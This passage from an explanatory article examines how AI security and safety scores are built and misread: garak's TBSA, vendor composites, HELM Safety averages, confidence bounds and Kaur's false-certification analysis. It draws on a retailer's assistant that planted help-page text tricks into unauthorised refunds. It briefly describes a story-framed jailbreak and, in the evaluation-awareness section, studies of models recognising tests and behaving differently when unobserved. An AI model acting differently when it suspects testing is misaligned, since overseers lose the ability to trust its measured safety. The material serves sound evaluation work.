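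garak's main report follows a different rule. It combines grades by taking the minimum, "to avoid obscuring important failures", according to garak. Under that rule, the seven grades in the example combine to 1. The same software can thus summarise the same results as the worst possible grade or as the middle of the scale.

The grades also discard information. garak's developers set the boundaries between them from experience. Two pass rates just either side of a boundary get different grades, while two that are further apart may share one. The pass rate is a share of all replies, so it understates what a persistent attacker could achieve. garak separately reports the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, but the TBSA doesn't use that figure.

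Garak's developers offer the TBSA for people who "absolutely have to" produce a single number. They call it a security risk to rely on the score instead of the scan's report, and tell readers not to do so or let others do so. The command that calculates the TBSA also prints a checksum, a short code derived from the scan. Two scores are not comparable if their checksums differ, which can happen when the scans used different versions of garak.

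### Good for a model, bad for an operator

The comparison in step 1 uses a Z-score, which measures how far a result lies from the average of a reference group:

Z = (target's pass rate − mean pass rate of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's pass rates are spread. A Z-score of +1 is one standard deviation better than the mean, and garak's *Calibration* treats it as the start of "much better than average". A score below −1 counts as much worse than average.

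A system can have a good Z-score and still have a low pass rate. Suppose the reference models resist a new attack only 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A system that resists it 40% of the time has a Z-score of (40 − 20) ÷ 10 = +2. It does much better than the reference models, but the attack still works on it 60% of the time.

The opposite can happen with an old attack. If the reference models resist it 98% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, a system that resists it 94% of the time has a Z-score of −2. The score is low even though only 6 in 100 attempts succeed, because other developers have already built models that resist the attack more often.

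Because garak keeps the lower grade, it marks down both systems. The relative result helps a buyer choose, but a fraudulent refund costs the retailer the same amount whether or not other retailers' assistants are worse.

The result also depends on which models are in the reference group. garak's developers look for recent models of small, medium and large size, and include at most two from each provider. They prefer models with openly available weights because these are easiest to test. A hosted model from a leading company may therefore look strong partly because of the models it is compared with, especially if the company also puts filters in front of it.

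Reading a Z-score as a rank also assumes that pass rates follow a bell curve, in which case about two-thirds of models fall between −1 and +1. The developers use a statistical test to check how closely the pass rates fit that curve. For attacks that most models resist, pass rates will tend to bunch just below 100%. If all the reference models had the same pass rate, the standard deviation would be zero and the formula would fail, so garak sets a minimum standard deviation. For such attacks, the size of the Z-score depends partly on the minimum chosen.

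garak isn't alone in grading on a curve. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists "relative safety" among the limitations of its grades, together with a limited set of hazards, artificial single prompts and substantial uncertainty.

### Composites from vendors and industry bodies

A buyer will probably see several other composite scores. Palo Alto Networks calculates a risk score for a customer's own system. F5 has two scores, the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) for models and the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) for whole systems, which can give conflicting results for the same model. RiskRubric, the Cloud Security Alliance's rating scheme, gives models letter grades. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the newest, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which appeared on 1 December 2026.

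| Composite | Scale | Ingredients | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks' risk score | 0–100, higher is worse | Number and severity of successful attacks | Not in the documentation |
| F5's CASI | Higher is better | Impact and complexity of attacks, least effort that breaks the model | Not in the launch announcement |
| F5's ARS | 0–100, higher is better | Attacker skill needed, endurance under long attack, clues that failed attacks give away | Not in the launch announcement |
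| RiskRubric | A–F | Six "pillars", one of which is security | Public |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Higher is better | Refusal of harmful requests, answers to harmless ones | Refusals count for more |

The first thing to check is whether a higher score means more risk or less. A 94 from Palo Alto Networks would mean that the system is close to the highest possible risk, so a slide that listed it beside the retailer's 94, which is a very good score, would make opposite results look the same.

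Palo Alto Networks also counts an attack prompt once no matter how many of its repeats succeed, as the retailer does with its goals. Its description refers to the number of successful attacks, not the share of attacks that succeed. Without the formula, a customer can't tell whether doubling the number of prompts would worsen the same system's score.

F5 designed CASI because it considers the plain attack success rate misleading. It argues that breaking a bicycle lock shouldn't count the same as stealing nuclear launch codes, which is a point about harm. But its next example is about difficulty, comparing a small model that gives in to a simple request with a larger one that only coordinated attackers can break. Harm and difficulty are different quantities, since an attack that empties a customer database can be easier than one that extracts only an insult. F5 names both as reasons for the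 score but doesn't give their weights, so a reader can't tell how much each contributes to a high CASI.

A CASI value isn't a pass rate, although it looks like one. In F5's *Adversarial Tales* (2026), which covers 55 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 92.54. The post also describes a recently published jailbreak that hides a harmful procedure in a short cyberpunk story and asks the model to analyse the plot. In the jailbreak study, which tested 26 models, the attack worked 35% of the time on Haiku 4.5. That was the lowest success rate for any model, and the average was 71.3%.

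F5 notes that the models that best resisted this jailbreak also lead its CASI ranking, and takes this as evidence that the score measures something real. That seems fair for the ranking. The gap between 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16.25 for Grok 4.3 probably reflects a large difference in security, but the scores don't predict how often a new attack will work.

The Cloud Security Alliance publishes RiskRubric's weights and is changing them for the second version. Security falls from 25% to 20%, reliability and privacy fall from 20% to 16%, and transparency and safety rise from 15% to 16%. It also replaces reputation with "excessive agency", which covers whether a system stays within its intended scope. The Alliance says the reputation pillar mixed up the vendor's record with the model's behaviour. If the weights add to 100%, reputation counted for 5% and excessive agency will count for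 16%.

Suppose the overall score is a weighted mean, and a model scores 95 on every pillar except security, where it scores 40. Under the old published weights, which give security 25%, it gets 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 40 ≈ 81. Under the new ones, which give security 20%, it gets 84. The score rises although the model is no safer, because its weakness against attack counts for less. The change may still be an improvement for companies that use agents, since agents can cause damage by exceeding their scope even when nobody is attacking them.

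A letter grade can also mislead readers about how much of the testing involved attacks. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) reports that at RiskRubric's launch, each model faced more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial ones. The report card grades each pillar separately, so a security team can read the security grade instead of the overall one.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index draws on five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. It uses a "refusal-weighted mean" to combine the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. Including harmless requests penalizes over-refusal, but any such mean lets a high rate on one measure offset a low rate on the other. For example, if refusals counted twice in an arithmetic mean, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests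 and answers 60% of harmless ones would score 86, the same as a model with 86% on both. The second model answers 14% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the first.

Artificial Analysis limits this first version to harms that almost everyone condemns. It lists the retailer's two biggest worries, malicious tool calls and the disclosure of personal data, for later releases. Artificial Analysis also runs open-weight models without safety classifiers but tests proprietary models through their developers' own services. This is a sensible way to represent what a determined misuser would face, but a retailer that put its own filter in front of an open-weight model could expect a different result.

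### When the scorer sells the remedy

Several of these scorers have a commercial interest in how customers respond to a score, because they also sell security products. Palo Alto Networks' report ends with suggested settings for its runtime security product. F5's announcement of CASI ends by offering F5 AI Red Team for the customer's own systems. In F5's release on the leaderboards, an analyst at the research firm IDC cites as an advantage that F5's customers get both the metrics and the tools for constraining their AI systems.

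The interests behind RiskRubric and the Safety Index are less direct. The Cloud Security Alliance built the first RiskRubric with the companies Harmonic, Haize Labs and Noma, according to its *RiskRubric Overview* (2025). Its *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* lists PointGuard, Deloitte Italy and Tumeryk as evaluation partners for the second version. According to SecurityBrief US, Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the concept paper for that version, so the company helped write the rules it now applies. The Alliance argues that several independent evaluators using a shared method will notice more than one alone. It also plans to add a confidence score.

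NVIDIA and Microsoft developed the risk taxonomy behind the Safety Index. On the day the index appeared, NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools that includes evaluations and further training to fix the weaknesses the evaluations find, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). NVIDIA also develops its own models. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, is a separate benchmarking company.

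A vendor that both scores a system and sells defences for it gains if the customer's score is poor before the purchase and better afterwards, and it controls the scoring formula both times. This doesn't prove that the score is wrong, and companies that sell defences often know a lot about attacks. The customer can protect itself by having someone else attack the system before and after the defence is installed. If only the vendor's score improves, the defence may be tuned to the vendor's attacks.

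### An average that hid a weakness

The same problem occurs in academic benchmarks that nobody sells. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, introduced a collection of five safety benchmarks from Stanford University, covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Its headline figure for each model is the plain mean of the five scores, each between 0 and 1. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, retrieved these figures on 3 November 2025:

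| Model | Average | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
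| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Grok-4's average of 0.84 suggests that it was somewhat less safe than GPT-5, but on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it scored 0.40 against GPT-5's 0.98. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, HELM sends these requests directly, without the 16 attack methods of the original HarmBench. The 0.40 therefore measures how Grok-4 handled direct requests.

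This is hard to see in the average because the other four benchmarks had become too easy to separate the models. All 24 of those scores lie between 0.92 and 1.00. HarmBench, the one informative benchmark, gets a fifth of the weight, so a gap of 0.58 on it adds only 0.12 to the gap between the averages. The benchmarks also measure different things. BBQ tests for social bias in answers to questions, and Grok-4's good result there raised its average but doesn't mean the model is harder to misuse.

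A different rule for combining the results, such as the harmonic mean, would have made the problem more visible but wouldn't have solved it. Grok-4's harmonic mean is 0.74, still well above 0.40.

*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 2025 models in ten domains, whereas HELM used five benchmarks. The models' mean scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. They did well in established domains such as misinformation, so a model's average depends on how many such domains the designers include, much as the retailer's pooled score depends on how many harmful requests the team downloads.

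### Arithmetic on grades

Averaging pass rates is at least valid arithmetic, since they are shares of a count. Averaging grades is harder to justify because grades are ordinal, meaning they rank results without fixing the distance between them. A 5 is better than a 4 and a 4 is better than a 3, but the two steps may not be equal.

Computer security has had the same argument about the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst rates a flaw's effect on confidentiality as none, low or high, and the formula replaces these words with 0, 0.22 and 0.56. Critics object that the analyst's ratings only give an order. Nobody measured a high impact as about two and a half times a low one, yet the formula multiplies such numbers and produces a score with a decimal place. Version 4.0 instead starts from experts' comparisons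 of groups of flaws, so it still relies on judgement but makes that judgement more explicit.

Critics also object that many teams repair flaws in order of their CVSS base score, even though that score describes how severe a flaw is, not how likely someone is to exploit it in a particular company.

The same objection applies to the TBSA. Suppose two systems each have grades on two tier 1 probes. The first gets 3 and 3, and the second gets 5 and 2. Their harmonic means are 3.0 and 2.9, so the first ranks higher. If we replace each grade with a typical pass rate, say 60% for a 2, 70% for a 3 and 98% for a 5, the order of the grades stays the same, but the harmonic means become 70% and 74%, and the second system ranks higher. The ranking depends on the spacing between the grades, which nobody had measured. garak's developers partly concede this when they describe the TBSA as a number that isn't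 necessarily "in a metric space", meaning that differences between scores may not be meaningful.

Converting letter grades to numbers causes the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates AI companies, not models, gives an A the value 4, a B 3 and so on down to 0 for an F. On that scale, an A and an F average to a C, so a company that does excellent work in one area and none in another would score the same as one that does passable work in both.

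Using a score in a ratio requires even stronger assumptions about its scale. F5's "Cost of Security" compares the cost of running a model with its CASI score. If F5 divides cost by score, a model that costs $1 and scores 16 comes to about 6 cents a point, while one that costs $10 and scores 93 comes to about 11 cents. The cheaper model looks like better value, even though it may be too insecure to use.

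Even a score built from accurate percentages doesn't measure harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 79% score safety only as pass or fail, ignoring severity. It warns that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

### When a composite is worth having

A composite score is still useful. F5's July ranking covers 55 models, and no purchasing team will read 55 full reports, but a rough score can narrow the list to five. A manager responsible for 40 AI assistants can use a score to decide which report to read first, and a mistake in that order matters little if she reads several. When a system is tested regularly, a falling score can prompt someone to look for the cause. An average is also steadier than its parts. If one refund goal breaks by chance, the refund pass rate falls by five points but the pooled score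 falls by only 0.2.

If a report doesn't publish a composite score, readers will still combine the results themselves. A director who sees five results as coloured tiles will combine them in her head, perhaps by counting the green ones. Nobody can check the weights she used, whereas people could at least criticise a written formula.

A composite score is most reliable for comparing systems when all its components favor the same system. In the HELM figures, GPT-5 did at least as well as Grok-4 on every benchmark, so any rule that rewards better results will put GPT-5 first. The order of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick depends on the rule, because Gemini is slightly ahead on the mean (0.914 against 0.906) and Llama is slightly ahead on the worst benchmark (0.66 against 0.65). A buyer can check whether a ranking depends on the rule by recalculating it under two or three rules.

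To decide which of her 40 assistants need attention first, the manager should sort them by their worst category, because an average would push an assistant with one severe weakness down the list. To track a trend, the team has to keep the test, the judge and the formula unchanged, or recalculate the old scores. For all three uses, whoever acts on the score needs access to the component results.

A composite score also works only for risks that the organisation is willing to trade against each other. For other risks, the organisation can set minimum requirements before averaging. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, takes this approach in its leaderboard for choosing models. A company first rules out every model that fails its essential security, compliance and infrastructure requirements, then compares the rest on capability, safety, cost and speed. The retailer could require a pass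 rate of at least 95% on refund goals. Its assistant's rate is 60%, so it would fail whichever of the four rules the retailer used to combine the results, including the one that gives 94.

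## How much evidence a good score carries

Suppose the retailer's developers repair the refund tool, and the team repeats the 20 refund goals with five tries at each, but no attempt succeeds. The pass rate for refunds is now 100%, above the 95% minimum, and the operator wants to let the assistant issue refunds without approval. An assistant that still had a weakness could pass all 20 goals by luck, and the team can calculate how serious that weakness might be.

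### The rule of three

Treat the tested goals as a random sample of all the refund attacks that matter to the retailer, and let *p* be the share of those attacks that would succeed within five tries. If the *n* tested goals are independent, none of them breaks with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

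(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If none of *n* attack trials succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. For 20 goals it gives 15%, while the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives 13.9%. The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials. For 520 trials without a success, the exact bound is 0.57%, or one in 174.

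The 95% means that if many teams ran their own tests and calculated this bound, it would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this assistant's true rate is below 13.9%, because that chance also depends on what the team knew before the test.

So the clean result doesn't yet show that the assistant meets the retailer's 95% minimum. The team would need to test 59 refund goals with no breaks to lower the upper bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. If one goal breaks, the team would need 93 goals to reach 5%. The team has to choose the number before it starts, because testers who keep adding goals until the result looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky run.

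### Intervals for the original test

When some attacks succeed, the estimate needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The standard exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. For 8 broken goals out of 20, the lower limit is the rate at which 8 or more would break only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 8 or fewer would. These are the intervals for the retailer's test before the repair:

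| Type of attack goal | Broken | ASR over goals | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful content | 5 of 250 | 2.0% | 0.7% to 4.6% |
| Off-policy answers | 8 of 100 | 8.0% | 3.5% to 15.2% |
| System-prompt disclosure | 6 of 80 | 7.5% | 2.8% to 15.6% |
| Customer-data disclosure | 3 of 50 | 6.0% | 1.3% to 16.5% |
| Unauthorised refunds | 8 of 20 | 40.0% | 19.1% to 63.9% |
| All goals | 30 of 500 | 6.0% | 4.1% to 8.5% |

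The true value behind the score of 94 could therefore be anywhere from 91.5 to 95.9, even if the judge made no mistakes. That interval is the second narrowest, after the one for harmful content, but it applies only to the team's particular mix of goals. The figures for the two outcomes the company fears most are much less certain. The rate for customer-data disclosure could be close to 1% or above 16%, so the team can't say whether it is a smaller problem than off-policy answers.

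A small test can show that a system is bad much more easily than it can show that one is good. Twenty goals were still enough for the original decision about refunds, because even at the lower limit, almost one refund attack in five would work, and no retailer would accept that.

Some tools calculate intervals automatically. garak uses the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed results and measures how much the rate varies between them. It calculates an interval only when there are at least 30 results, and it assumes that the detector makes no errors unless it has measurements of the detector's performance. Unlike the rule of three, a plain bootstrap also fails when no attack succeeds. If none of 520 attacks succeeded, no sample drawn from those results will contain a success either, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

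### Common failures and rare ones

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, calculates how often a system with a given failure rate *p* would still get a clean result. The probability is again (1 − *p*)^*n*, and Kaur calls it the false-certification probability.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
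|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. A system that fails once in 100 prompts should fail about five times on AdvBench, so a result with no failures would be very surprising. A system that fails once in 1,000 should average about 0.5 failures, so no failures is the most likely result. A score with no failures is therefore strong evidence that failures aren't common, but almost no evidence that rare ones don't exist.

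The same reasoning applies to the retailer's 20 clean refund goals. If the repair had done nothing and 40% of attacks still worked, the chance of a clean result would have been 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. If the repair had reduced the rate to 10%, the chance would have been 12%. The team can be confident that the repair lowered the success rate of attacks like these, but not that it lowered it enough.

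A false-certification probability of 59% does not mean that a system with a clean result has a 59% chance of being unsafe. To calculate that chance, the team also needs to say what it would count as safe and how likely it thought each possibility was beforehand. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate *p*ᵤ and an acceptable rate *p*ₛ, which in most of the examples is half of *p*ᵤ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

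Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

Multiplying the earlier odds of the elevated rate by Λ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 would almost rule out the elevated rate. Suppose the team initially considered the two rates equally likely. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run on 520 prompts has a ratio of 0.77, and the probability of the elevated rate falls from 50% to 44%. If they are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability falls to 7%.

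Solving for *n* gives the number of prompts needed for a clean result to reduce the odds to a chosen fraction τ:

*n* ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − *p*ᵤ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₛ)]

| A clean result should divide the odds by | Elevated rate 1% | Elevated rate 0.1% | Elevated rate 0.01% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Testing for a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts. Which row to use depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If releasing a bad system would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a good one, release is worthwhile only once the odds of the elevated rate are down to 1 to 100. If the odds start out even, the clean result has to divide them by 100. If earlier evidence has already brought them down to 1 to 10, the clean result only has to divide them by 10.

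Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Under that limit, a clean result can't even halve the odds that the assistant has an elevated failure rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For failures that rare, a team needs another kind of evidence. The retailer might rely on a payment system that rejects any refund larger than the original order, whatever the assistant requests.

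### Clean sheets and single failures

Kaur concludes that, for 520 prompts and an elevated rate above about 0.13%, a clean sheet is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is easy to misread as meaning that a clean sheet could outweigh a failure that somebody has found. But at an elevated rate of 1%, the elevated-rate hypothesis predicts about five failures and the lower-rate hypothesis predicts between two and three, so observing only one is also evidence for the lower rate, though weaker than observing none. Kaur states this later in the preprint, and the formula shows that one failure counts against the system only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%.

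For rarer failures, finding one is much stronger evidence than a clean result. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100,000, one failure in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds that the rate is elevated, while a clean result barely changes them. If the team can reproduce an unauthorised refund, that proves the assistant can issue one, however many other tests come back clean.

Most of the mathematics here is standard, and Kaur claims none of it as new. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published the analysis behind the rule of three in a medical journal in 1983, the Clopper-Pearson interval dates from 1934, and the false-certification table follows from elementary probability. The framework adds the comparison with half the elevated rate, the limit of 100,000 prompts, and the use of both to decide what a developer may claim.

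The failure rates are also assumptions. Kaur says that published estimates for leading models are sparse, and applies the same assumed rates to all eight suites. The suites are only loosely comparable, because one measures over-refusal and another is a multiple-choice test. The main finding doesn't depend on these choices. If the acceptable rate were zero instead of half the elevated rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio for 520 clean prompts would be 0.59 instead of 0.77, which is still weak evidence.

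### Attacks that work on every system

A failure rate depends on the attack as well as the system, so Kaur extends the framework to stronger attackers by replacing the two failure rates with *q*₁, the chance that a testing procedure breaks a bad system, and *q*₀, the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result keeps the same form:

Λ = [(1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

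Suppose a skilled attacker would break 90% of bad systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then one-ninth as likely on a bad system as on an acceptable one (0.1 ÷ 0.9), so it divides the odds that the system is bad by nine. If replayed fixed prompts each succeed 0.1% of the time on a bad system and 0.05% on an acceptable one, about 4,400 would have to fail without a single success to lower the odds as much. These rates are illustrative, but a few strong attacks can provide more evidence than thousands of weak ones.

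An attack that breaks 90% of bad systems and 90% of acceptable ones has a ratio of 1, so despite its high success rate, its failure against a particular system is no evidence of whether that system is bad or acceptable. If it breaks 90% of bad systems and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns divide the odds that the system is bad by less than eight. An attack that never works on anything also has a ratio of 1. The fixed template that scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini, with every defence and with none, came close to this case.

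To estimate *q*₁, a team needs a positive control, a system it knows to be bad. The retailer already has one in the unrepaired assistant, and can run any new attack against it. If the attack can't get a refund out of that version, its failure against the repaired version is weak evidence that the repair worked. *q*₀ is harder to estimate, since nobody can be sure that a system is acceptable. If the team can only say that *q*₀ is below some limit, it can use that limit to get a cautious value for the evidence.

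### Fewer trials than prompts

All of these formulas count independent trials. Many test collections contain groups of prompts that come from one template or reword one request, and a system that resists one prompt in a group will probably resist the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average size of a group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 274. With groups of 25 and the same ρ, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 153, which raises the upper bound after a clean result from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur warns that this is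 an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups when a team needs a precise interval.

AdvBench's 520 requests include duplicates and near-duplicates. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used only 50 of them, a subset that earlier researchers had selected to remove the repetition. A clean result on 50 independent requests has an upper bound of 5.8%, about ten times the 0.57% bound for 520. The full set probably provides more evidence than 50 independent requests would, because the discarded requests aren't all exact copies, but a team that quotes 0.57% is assuming that all 520 are independent.

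Repeated attempts at the same goal are also correlated. The retailer made 100 attempts at its 20 refund goals, but with ρ = 0.5 they provide only about as much evidence as 33 independent attempts. This is why the bound above uses 20 goals rather than 100 attempts.

A bound also applies only to the unit the team counted, so finding no successes with one try per request gives no bound on what a persistent user would get. Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B unchanged, once each, and a judge built on Qwen3 found no successes. When they sent each request 100 times, the same judge found at least one success for half of them. That 50% may be too high, because the judge's accuracy is unknown and some responses were incoherent.

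Kaur finds a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's own report on Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts, and four of them produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

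The difference between prompts and trials is largest for adaptive attacks. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial requires a fresh start, with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. If the retailer hires three experts to attack the refund tool for a week each and all of them fail, *n* is 3. The upper bound on the chance that a fourth, equally skilled attacker would succeed is then 63%, no matter how many messages the first three sent. Likewise, the 16 copies of a language model that shared notes in Google DeepMind's attack program counted as one trial per scenario.

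If the experts would have broken most bad systems and few acceptable ones, their three failures are still strong evidence, by the likelihood-ratio calculation, that this system is acceptable. But that conclusion requires an estimate of their skill, which the count of failures doesn't provide.

### Test prompts and real traffic

A confidence bound covers only attacks drawn from the same source as the tested ones. Kaur describes an extreme case in which a system fails on one type of request that hardly ever appears in the test but makes up almost all of its real traffic. The system could pass the test and fail nearly every day. A clean result therefore puts no limit on the failure rate after release unless there is some reason to think the test resembles real use.

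Kaur measured part of this gap by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that real users had sent to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 for similarity of wording with each other, but only 0.06 with the users' questions. Comparing meaning instead of wording gave nearly the same figures. This difference is a weak objection to a security test, because most users aren't attackers and attack prompts ought to look different from theirs. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

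All 20 of the retailer's refund goals use text planted in help pages, so the clean result doesn't cover instructions that fraudsters put in an uploaded receipt or an order's delivery notes. The retailer can check the assistant's logs for attempts by any of these routes, although a successful attacker may leave nothing that looks suspicious.

### When a model recognises the test

Language models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of conversations and coding sessions as tests or real use. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test record a higher "test" rating than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing would score 0.5. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

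Li and colleagues asked the question directly, so their figures show what models can recognise when prompted, not what they notice during an ordinary task. Searching a model's output for remarks such as "this looks like a test" doesn't reliably show whether it has noticed either. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models and found internal signals in all of them that separated test prompts from real ones. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test prompts contained no sign that it had noticed, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses contained one. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

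Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's report that the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse when Anthropic suppressed its internal signals of test recognition. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be less safe in real use than in tests, or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also consider this with real users. According to Bharadwaj, work by the company Goodfire and UK AISI found that newer open models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their measured safety. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such mentions had little effect on what reasoning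 models did.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, help explain why these results are hard to interpret. They identified the neurons in the model QwQ-32B whose activity changed most, up or down, when it wrote that it was being tested. When they held 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity in the rest of the model's reasoning, such remarks almost disappeared, and the model also refused fewer harmful requests. Losing these remarks accounted for only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, while about half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing. An experiment that suppresses test recognition may therefore also damage the model's ability to refuse, and researchers could mistake this damage for how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

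The effect can also go in either direction. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described the situation as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described it as a test of its boundaries. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily if it infers that nothing real is at stake. Recognising a test could therefore make a model look less safe than it is.

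The possible error in the other direction can be large, and it is more dangerous for an operator. If a model recognises four out of five test prompts as tests and resists every attack in those, but behaves in the fifth as it would in real use, its failure rate in real use is five times its rate in the test. The upper bound from 520 clean prompts is then 2.9% instead of 0.57%. If the model recognises every test prompt, the clean result gives no bound at all. Nobody has measured this ratio for attacks like the retailer's, and most of the research concerns harmful requests or general alignment rather than text hidden in a help page.

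The retailer can at least make its tests harder to recognise. Its testers can use the ordinary website, with accounts that have plausible names and order histories, and ask for believable amounts. To check whether this works, they can mix their transcripts with real customer conversations and ask the model which are tests, as Li and colleagues did. If the model can't tell them apart even when asked, it is unlikely to recognise a test unprompted. If it can, the team should treat a clean result with more caution.

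### From a rate to a number of failures

A low failure rate can still mean many failures. If 0.1% of hostile requests succeed and the system receives 100,000 of them, the expected number of failures is 100. A 520-prompt test of the same system would find no failures 59% of the time. Such a result only limits the rate to 0.57%, which would allow about 570 failures in the 100,000 requests.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to cheat the retailer's assistant out of a refund, each making five attempts at one goal, as in the test. With 20 clean goals, the upper bound of 13.9% means up to 139 wrong refunds a year, or $5,560 at $40 each. With 299 clean goals, the bound is 1%, which means up to ten wrong refunds, or $400. The retailer can compare these amounts with the cost of having an employee approve every refund and the cost of writing 279 more goals.

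These are averages for attackers who work separately. Real attackers copy each other, so if somebody posts a working attack online, hundreds of people may use it in the same week. A year with an expected ten failures could have none or several hundred. A daily limit on automatic refunds would cap the loss in a bad week, and the company could set one without knowing the failure rate.

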